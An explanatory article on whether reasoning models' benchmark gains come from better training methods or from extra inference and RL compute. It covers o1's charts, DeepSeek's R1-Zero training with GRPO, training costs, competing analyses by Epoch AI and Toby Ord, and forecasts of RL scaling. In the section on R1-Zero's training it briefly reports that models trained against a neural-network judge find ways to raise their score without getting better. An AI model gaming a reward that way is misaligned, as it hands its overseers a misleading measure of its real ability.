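# Do reasoning models' gains count as compute scaling or algorithmic innovation?

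## How reasoning models are made and what they cost

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought includes trial calculations, checks and abandoned attempts. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models were far better than their predecessors at mathematics, science and programming, and researchers have disagreed ever since about why. The training method was new, but the models also use much more computation on each answer, and they start from ordinary language models that already took a great deal of computation to train.

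The disagreement matters because a developer pays for training once, but running the model costs money for every answer. If the gains came mostly from training, they get cheaper per use as use grows, whereas gains from longer answers have to be paid for each time. The source of the gains also affects forecasts. A jump that came from a good idea might be repeated with another one, but a jump that came from spending ten times more per answer will be repeated only if someone spends ten times more again.

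Reasoning models use three kinds of computation, or "compute". Pre-training compute is used to train a model to predict the next token (a short word or part of one) in a very large body of text. RL compute is used for the reinforcement learning that follows, including generating the practice answers. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is used each time the finished model answers, and for a given model it grows with the number of tokens written.

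An algorithmic innovation is a change in method or data that gives more capability from the same compute. Analysts sometimes express its size as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Reasoning models fit this scheme poorly because the new method's most visible effect is to make the model use more compute.

### The o1 chart

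*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, led with results on AIME, a 15-question competition for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Every answer is a number, so a program can mark it. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems (the appendix gives 9.3% for a single attempt). The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. Unless it noted otherwise, OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum inference setting, so even the single-attempt score reflects both better training and more computation per question.

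A two-panel chart above the results shows o1's accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute (left) and inference compute (right). The points in each panel lie close to a straight line. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

A straight line on such an axis means that

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so each further b points of accuracy cost ten times as much as everything spent up to then. Suppose b were 20 (an invented figure, since OpenAI gave none). Going from 20% to 40% would take ten times the compute, going on to 60% would take a hundred times the original amount, and 80% would take a thousand. Steady gains, exponentially growing cost.

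The philosopher Toby Ord critiqued OpenAI's chart in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. The chart's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line makes modest returns look healthy. Readers are more used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line understates rapid growth.

Ord's more damaging point concerns brute force. In a 2024 paper called *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues ran ordinary language models on the same problem over and over, up to thousands of times, and took the best attempt. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Take a problem that a model gets right 1% of the time. Ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand make it nearly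 certain. Against a logarithmic axis that is an S-curve with a fairly straight middle, and the measured curves did look roughly straight between about 20% and 80%. So did o1's. From the chart alone, nobody can tell o1's method from asking an older model many times. Ord guessed that o1 does beat brute force, since otherwise it should not have taken so long to develop, but he thought OpenAI's data offered little evidence for it and no way to tell by how much. (He later returned to the chart to compare the slopes of its two lines.)

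Using more compute moves a model along its curve of score against compute, whereas a better method changes the curve. The method might reduce the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which shifts the curve to the left, or, more impressively, make the curve steeper or raise its ceiling. Telling a better method from more compute requires comparing two models at the same level of compute, and OpenAI's early charts did not include such a comparison. When o3 followed o1 a few months later, OpenAI reported 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, against 32% for the best o1 result. But the high-compute o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute o1 and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark.

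Ord did find signs of a shift in the curve. A given score seemed to cost about a third as much with the regular version of o1 as with the pre-release version. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithmic improvements had been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. On that reading, o1 included roughly a normal year's worth of innovation, along with a great deal of extra spending. Ord acknowledged, though, that the data are thin.

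### Training R1-Zero, step by step

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the method as reinforcement learning that improves an implicit search, carried out in the chain of thought with no separate search program. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, in January 2025, did publish its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, the simpler of the two, in enough detail to follow.

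DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active for any one token) that it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* as training on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. DeepSeek skipped this stage because Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, since people tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts when they write up an answer.

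Each training step used 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, 512 in all, and was briefly instructed to give its reasoning before its answer. A program then scored the responses. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, while code was run against test cases. An equally weighted format reward went to responses that kept the reasoning inside its tags. Neither people nor software graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to score automatically. It also avoided using a neural network as the judge, because over a long training run the model tends to find ways to raise its score from such a judge without getting better.

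The marks then had to become a training signal. DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards, the score of answer i, its "advantage", is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were correct, it would get +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. The update makes every token in the above-average answers somewhat more likely, including any mistakes in a correct answer's reasoning, and every token in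 the other answers somewhat less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the process stable. Training then moves on to the next 32 questions.

If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the strength of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. This is 0.433 in the example, zero for a unanimous group, and at most 0.5, when the group is evenly split. They also give the chance of a unanimous group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, for a model that succeeds with probability p and writes G answers. At a 1% success rate and 16 answers, the chance is 85%. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only build on what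 the model already sometimes gets right.

The same arithmetic leaves room for ordinary algorithmic innovation. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups, which brought a model to the same performance faster. GRPO also made training more efficient. It removed the second network that the older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out, and that network is usually about as large as the model. Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a smaller model and found that the older one did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO therefore reduced the compute and tuning that training needed, but it is hard to credit the large gain in reasoning to the formula itself.

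### Scores and lengths rose together

R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Majority voting over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. For most of the run, DeepSeek cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. At step 8,200 it doubled the limit to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped. The word "wait", nearly absent early in training, spiked at about the same time. The credit is hard to divide between compute and algorithms because the best-documented run in the field improved the model's method while also increasing its token use, and one of its clearest gains came when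 DeepSeek let the model write more.

Some of the extra length may be a side effect of the training algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO, in its common form, divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, limited this growth while maintaining reasoning performance. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, argues that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias is not very significant. Even if Liu and colleagues are right about its size, the bias explains padding in failed answers, not a fivefold rise in accuracy. But it does mean that a token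 count can overstate how much computation the gain required.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, the older GPT-4o remained far behind R1, the more polished counterpart of R1-Zero, even when it generated more tokens in total. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, using fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o answers use more tokens than one R1 answer, but taking a majority vote among them barely helped. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. Independent attempts don't let a model go back and correct its mistakes, as it can in a long chain of thought.

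That is better evidence against the brute-force reading than anything in OpenAI's chart, but it has two limitations. First, voting is a weak form of brute force because it fails whenever the right answer is in the minority. Picking the best attempt with a reliable checker would work better. Second, GPT-4o comes from a different company. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base but lacks its reasoning training, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, so the gap to explain is about 40 points, not 70. How much of such a gap remains when both models use the same number of tokens has to be measured separately.

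### The bill

A supplement to the DeepSeek paper lists the training time in hours on the H800, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and the cost at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The pre-training figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
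| Reinforcement learning of R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training of R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) rounds this to 100,000 GPU-hours and divides it by the 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pre-training to get 3.75% of pre-training compute. Including the fine-tuning data and R1 itself brings the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or about 5% of the GPU-hours used for the base model, which is the figure in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). These ratios of chip time match ratios of actual computation only if the chips were equally busy in both stages, and chips in reinforcement learning can sit idle while long answers finish.

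The sum is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues mention preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which their table of costs does not list, and describe failed attempts at other methods. Still, a second public figure is of the same order of magnitude. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, took three weeks on 512 H800s, about 258,000 GPU-hours or $0.53 million.

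If training were the only cost, a jump from 15.6% to 77.9% for under 4% more training would be an enormous algorithmic gain. But inference also adds to the cost, and R1 generated about twelve times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the contest problems. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million practice answers (10,400 steps of 512) at roughly four cents each, including the cost of updating the model. A service that answered a few million hard questions at similar length could spend as much on inference as DeepSeek spent on the reinforcement learning.

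The share did not stay near 4% either. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor between two generations of xAI's Grok. DeepSeek's bill shows how cheap the first large gains were, but not what developers spend now.

### What the base model brought, and what passed to smaller ones

Guo and colleagues give much of the credit to pre-training, writing that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from a great deal of mathematics and code. Its training data also included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. A model trained on such data can produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning then selects among them. Liu and colleagues ran the base model on 500 problems and found that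 it wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work before any reinforcement learning. Such passages are more common in R1-Zero, where they found that the passages do not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

Size seemed to matter as well. DeepSeek's early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the answers became longer and repetitive. The same approach worked at 32 billion and above. In the same paper, however, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, against 7.9% for its conventionally tuned version. Training data may therefore matter as much as size. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have been trained on a reasoning model's output from the web.

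R1 came from a longer pipeline. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 examples, and then applied a second round of reinforcement learning. The extra stages added little on AIME, where R1 scored 79.8% and R1-Zero 77.9%. They helped more with programming, and most with following instructions and writing in a single language.

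DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models, a technique called distillation, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's result. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the same test, compared with 47.0% for a copy that instead went through more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning.

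The whole set of examples comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data. For the developer of the small model, this fits the standard definition of algorithmic innovation, because better data produces far more capability with almost no extra training compute. But the small model's training compute doesn't include the RL compute needed to train R1 first. Distilled models also learn to write long answers as R1 does, since the mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens each. A distilled model therefore avoids most of the training compute but still produces long answers, at a lower price per token because the model is smaller.

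## Two measurements of the first gains

Two analyses in 2025 measured the gain from the first reasoning models, partly from the same data, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI called the gain a major algorithmic innovation. Ord credited most of it to longer answers in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (3 October).

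### Converting the gain into pre-training compute

Ho and Berg asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the compute used to train them and fitted an S-shaped curve. To get the compute-equivalent gain, they divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's training compute.

Matching o1 at its high setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, would have taken about nine times GPT-4o's compute through ordinary scaling. The reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their base models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord later estimated that the first generation had used roughly 1% more.

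Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with other OpenAI models and with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also used two mathematics benchmarks, the hardest level of MATH and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of AIME-style practice problems. The results ran from 1 (no gain) to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. They thought reasoning was plausibly a bigger step on these benchmarks than the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

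The gain was also fairly broad. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores hardly improved for guessing where a photograph was taken or for writing fiction. But benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which reasoning models handle best.

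Ho and Berg called several features of their own method "quite suspicious". They had few data points, and some of the models may have seen the test questions in training. They also had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from (o3 may have come from GPT-4.1). One bias probably makes the estimate too low. Successive GPT models benefited from better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve rises faster than it would from compute alone, which makes o1's score seem reachable with less compute than it would actually take. Where the gain is very large, the equivalent training run could not be done, because there is not enough text to train on.

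The most important caveat here is that reasoning models write much more per answer, and the calculation ignores the extra text. Ho and Berg could examine this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) confirms that the same model runs in both modes. Ho and Berg assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They computed the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off and then with thinking on, and divided the second by the first. They found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain.

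"Equal" here means equal multipliers, so a total gain of 10 would split into roughly 3.2 × 3.2. Even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so the half attributed to training partly reflects extra inference compute.

### Comparing the models at equal length

Ord took the same data and removed that overlap. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, with thinking off and at several thinking budgets. The points lay close to a straight line. He extended the line back to the number of tokens that 3.5 Sonnet used and measured how far 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below it. This gap is the RL boost, the part of the gain that remains when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain, along the line up to the longest answers, is inference scaling.

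| Benchmark | RL boost | Gain from inference scaling | Inference scaling's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The totals are within a point of the scores in Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a page of benchmark results. Those scores rise from 57% to 91% on MATH level 5, from 55% to 79% on GPQA Diamond and from 8% to 58% on Mock AIME. On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's answers.

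On MATH, the line rises 28 points for a 30-fold increase in tokens, or 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that slope, writing two to three times as much is worth 6 to 9 points, at least as much as the whole RL boost. Much of the apparent gain from better training in 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off therefore probably comes from longer answers.

Ord, like Ho and Berg, assumes that Anthropic built 3.7 Sonnet from 3.5. If Anthropic started from something better, the RL boost includes that improvement too, and RL itself contributed even less at equal length, which would strengthen his conclusion. It would be more worrying if Claude were unusual, since he had only this one pair of models.

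Ord's straight-line trend is a weaker point, because the true trend must bend to keep scores between 0% and 100%. The problem is clearest on Mock AIME, where the base model starts at only 8%, and Ord says the straight line accounts for some of the extreme ratio there. Percentage points also understate progress near 100%, since a model at 91% can gain only nine more. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, stretch the scale near both limits. Converting Ord's figures to log-odds changes RL's share from 18% to 12% on MATH, from 37% to 33% on GPQA Diamond and from 8% to 17% on Mock AIME. This correction is rough because it keeps his straight-line estimates, but Ord also tried several S-shaped trends and found the RL boost substantially smaller than the inference gain with each one.

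### Why the verdicts differ

Ho and Berg's headline figure does not count inference compute, while Ord holds it fixed. If a training method's only effect were to let a model make good use of answers 30 times as long, Ho and Berg would measure a large compute-equivalent gain, Ord would measure an RL boost of zero, and both would be correct.

The two analyses also use different units. Ho and Berg divide one amount of compute by another, while Ord subtracts percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds many points in the middle and few near the ends, so equal multipliers can add very different numbers of points. The analyses' percentages could therefore differ even if both had treated tokens the same way.

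Ord describes the inference gain as something that RL opens up, so he doesn't deny that RL made the long answers useful. His 82% means that a user who wants the 28 extra points has to pay for the tokens each time, not that 3.5 Sonnet could have gained those points by writing more.

### Dividing the credit for 34 points

The MATH figures fit into a table with two rows and two columns.

| | Base model's usual length | About 30 times as many tokens |
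|---|---|---|
| Without RL | 57% | unknown |
| With RL | 63% | 91% |

Epoch AI measured the 57% and 91% scores, while the 63% comes from Ord's line. How much credit RL deserves depends on the base model's score with 30 times the tokens, which is missing.

Suppose the extra tokens alone would do nothing for the base model, so that the missing score is also 57%. Adding RL first, as Ord does, credits it with 6 of the 34 points, or 18%. Adding the tokens first credits RL with all 34 points, because the tokens alone add nothing. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, a standard compromise from game theory, averages over both orders and credits RL with 20 points, or 59%.

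Now suppose the base model would gain 10 points from the extra tokens, reaching 67%. RL still adds 6 points when it comes first, but only 24 when it comes last. The average is 15 of 34, or 44%. In general, if the base model gains g points, RL's average share is (40 − g)/68. The share is half at g = 6 and falls to Ord's 18% only at g = 28, where the base model would gain as much from the extra tokens as the reasoning model does.

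So the dispute over credit comes down largely to something that can be tested: how much an ordinary model gains from more inference compute.

### What extra compute does for a base model

The answer depends on how the model spends the compute. The simplest way is to sample many answers and take a vote. This helped GPT-4o only slightly more on GPQA Diamond than on AIME. OpenAI reported that voting over 64 answers raised its GPQA score from 50.6% to 56.1%, while o1 scored 77.3% with one answer per question. Using 64 times the tokens therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

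Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried a more elaborate method called power sampling on small open models. The sampler repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the versions to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It uses extra compute but no further training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it added between 2 and 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of what RL added. On the harder AIME problems it gave no consistent gain. Nobody has shown that the MATH-500 proportion holds for Claude on MATH level 5. If it did, the missing score would be 6 to 9 points above 57%, and RL's average share would be between 46% and 50%.

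Making the base model reflect more didn't work either. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer and the base model hardly ever, so they inserted the word into the base model's answers by a fixed rule. Accuracy on AIME fell from 10% to 4.5%. They recovered 90% of RL's gain by letting the RL-trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time, and leaving the rest to the base model. This also nearly doubled the length of the answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the RL-trained model's own. Because the same few choices raised both accuracy and length, it is hard to separate the gain in accuracy from the extra length.

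Base models look far better when one success among many attempts is enough. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models were clearly ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also causes the model to lose some of the rarer ones.

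Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems. But a high pass@k is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt is right, and choosing the most common answer will usually miss one that turns up twice in 256 attempts. Programmers can often run tests to find the right attempt, but a user with a mathematics question usually has no answer key. Yue and colleagues say that they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do, and that it doesn't measure practical usefulness.

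A score at high k is therefore an upper bound on the missing score for a user without a perfect checker, and the bound is sometimes very loose. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, from the product line that Ord studied. On GPQA Diamond, 3.5 Sonnet averaged 56.9%, but it had at least one right answer in five attempts on 75.8% of questions, almost matching 3.7 Sonnet's average of 76.8%. This is weak evidence that sampling can replace RL, because the questions have four options and five blind guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵).

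The result is different on 3SAT, where answers are harder to guess. The model has to find values for a set of variables that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Five attempts with a perfect checker raised 3.5 Sonnet's score from 12.9% to 25.7%, while 3.7 Sonnet averaged 61.8%. Balachandran and colleagues also found large gaps on AIME and a collection of olympiad problems.

Later work has not settled whether RL takes models beyond what their base models can reach. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a tie at 256 attempts, with the base model at 61.6% and the RL-trained model at 61.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model solved only after RL, and found that its base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026)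 finds that some problems the base model failed 256 times in a row become solvable during RL. It attributes the decline in scores at many attempts to overtraining, which can hide new abilities in the overall score.

That last result is suggestive, but 256 failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. For a user, though, a solution that rare is hardly different from none, because it is useless without a very good checker and a large budget.

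### Amplification and discovery in chess

It is hard to see what RL changed in language models because nobody can list and grade every possible next step in an argument, but this is possible for moves in chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that explore several lines of play before choosing one, and applied RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

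On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5% into the model's top three. RL also reinforced wrong moves on hard puzzles, and for most model sizes the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts hardly rose.

These results make the disagreement over Yue and colleagues' findings look smaller. A move with a 5% probability rarely appears in a single attempt, but it appears at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time. Making it the first choice greatly helps anyone who gets only one answer, but it doesn't expand what the model can eventually find. The missing score in the two-by-two table would then be high with a perfect checker and low without one.

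Shen and colleagues also measured how the return on RL depends on the pre-training beneath it. Their joint scaling law is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

R is the single-attempt score after RL, and C is the RL compute. L is the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pre-training tokens. The first term, f(L), is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C₀, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adds g points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, and g grows with both N and T, but more strongly with T. The law holds only over the middle range of scores, before the models begin to saturate the test.

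Better pre-training therefore raises the level that a model reaches and makes further RL more productive. Even so, Shen and colleagues estimated from the fitted law that the best share of compute for RL rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

The models are tiny by current standards, and chess is a narrow domain. But a 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics: checkpoints with more pre-training improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 therefore depends on the base model as well as the training method, and the same RL would probably have produced a smaller gain on a weaker base.

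## What more reinforcement learning buys

The first reasoning models needed very little RL compute, and developers soon began to use more. How far the gains can continue depends on how much each further tenfold increase in RL compute improves the models. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025), argued that it improves them little, and that scaling RL had been worthwhile only because developers started with almost no RL compute.

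### From the o1 chart to a factor of a million

Ord compared the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart, whose unnumbered compute axes each seem to cover about a hundredfold range. Across that range, more inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% takes either 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

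The 10,000-fold estimate depends heavily on how one reads the chart. If the gain is 33 points, slightly more than half of 60, then 60 points would take about 4,000 times the RL compute. A chart from OpenAI's o3 launch gives a result closer to Ord's. It shows accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, with o1 covering the first three tenfold steps and o3 the last. At 15.5 points per step, 60 points would take about 7,000 times the compute.

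Ord also compared models by the number of tokens they use. If his ratio is right, ten times the RL compute should improve performance as much as about √10, or 3.2, times the inference compute. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times o1's RL compute, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. But Ord had to assume that GPT-5 used another ten times the RL compute, so this comparison adds little evidence. The newer models may also have had better base models or training data, in which case RL compute contributed even less than he calculated.

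The last step brings in pre-training. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord relied on estimates, from a 2021 paper by Jones and from Epoch AI, that matching such a jump through inference takes about 1,000 times the compute. That is three tenfold steps of inference, and so six of RL:

100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL.

Ord called this an educated guess. Small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the result because the slopes are in the exponent. Using the 33 and 60 points read from the o1 chart lowers the last figure from 1,000,000 to about 285,000. Both figures are far out of reach for a developer whose RL compute already matches its pre-training compute.

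### Why the early increases were cheap

A tenfold increase in RL compute costs little while RL is a small part of training. In the table, pre-training compute is 1.

| RL compute before the increase | Total before | Total after RL grows tenfold | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord used the first row to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. With 9% more training compute, OpenAI got an improvement that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer. xAI seemed to be at the third row in July 2025, when its launch video for Grok 4 showed a chart with roughly equal bars for pre-training and RL compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in RL compute beyond GPT-5, after which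 further RL scaling would add substantially to total training compute.

Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by then, while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his estimate of how RL gains compare with pre-training gains, this doubling gave developers roughly one GPT-sized step, which would have required a hundredfold increase through pre-training. For another millionfold increase in RL compute, he calculated that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips it used to train Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the original data centre, then use five years of the world's electricity.

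Epoch AI had forecast in May 2025 that growth in RL compute would slow. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about 20 months, rather than the four months between o1 and o3.

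The forecast's starting point rested on weak evidence. Epoch AI put R1's RL compute at about 20% of pre-training, well above the 5% of chip time that DeepSeek reported. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 with RL compute below 1% of its base model's pre-training, but Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on R1's answers. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL a developer used. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips, and acknowledged that better data or algorithms, rather than compute, might have caused most of the progress.

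### Longer answers and the slope

Ord linked the poor returns to how little information RL provides. In pre-training the model gets feedback on every token, while in RL it may get a single right-or-wrong mark after thousands of tokens. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

In an online discussion of the essay, a reader whom Ord addressed as Jacob pointed out that this explains the wrong thing. Suppose RL wastes compute by a constant factor k. Then

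score = a + b × log(C/k) = (a − b × log k) + b × log C.

The waste lowers the whole line without changing its slope, b. The slope falls only if RL becomes more wasteful as training goes on. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't account for the lower slope, and the two of them looked for one that did.

They identified answer length as a candidate explanation. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. If length is proportional to the step number, the compute for n steps is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, or about n²/2, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score is linear in the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half as steep. Jacob generalised the result to length that grows as the k-th power of the step number,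 where the slope is divided by k + 1.

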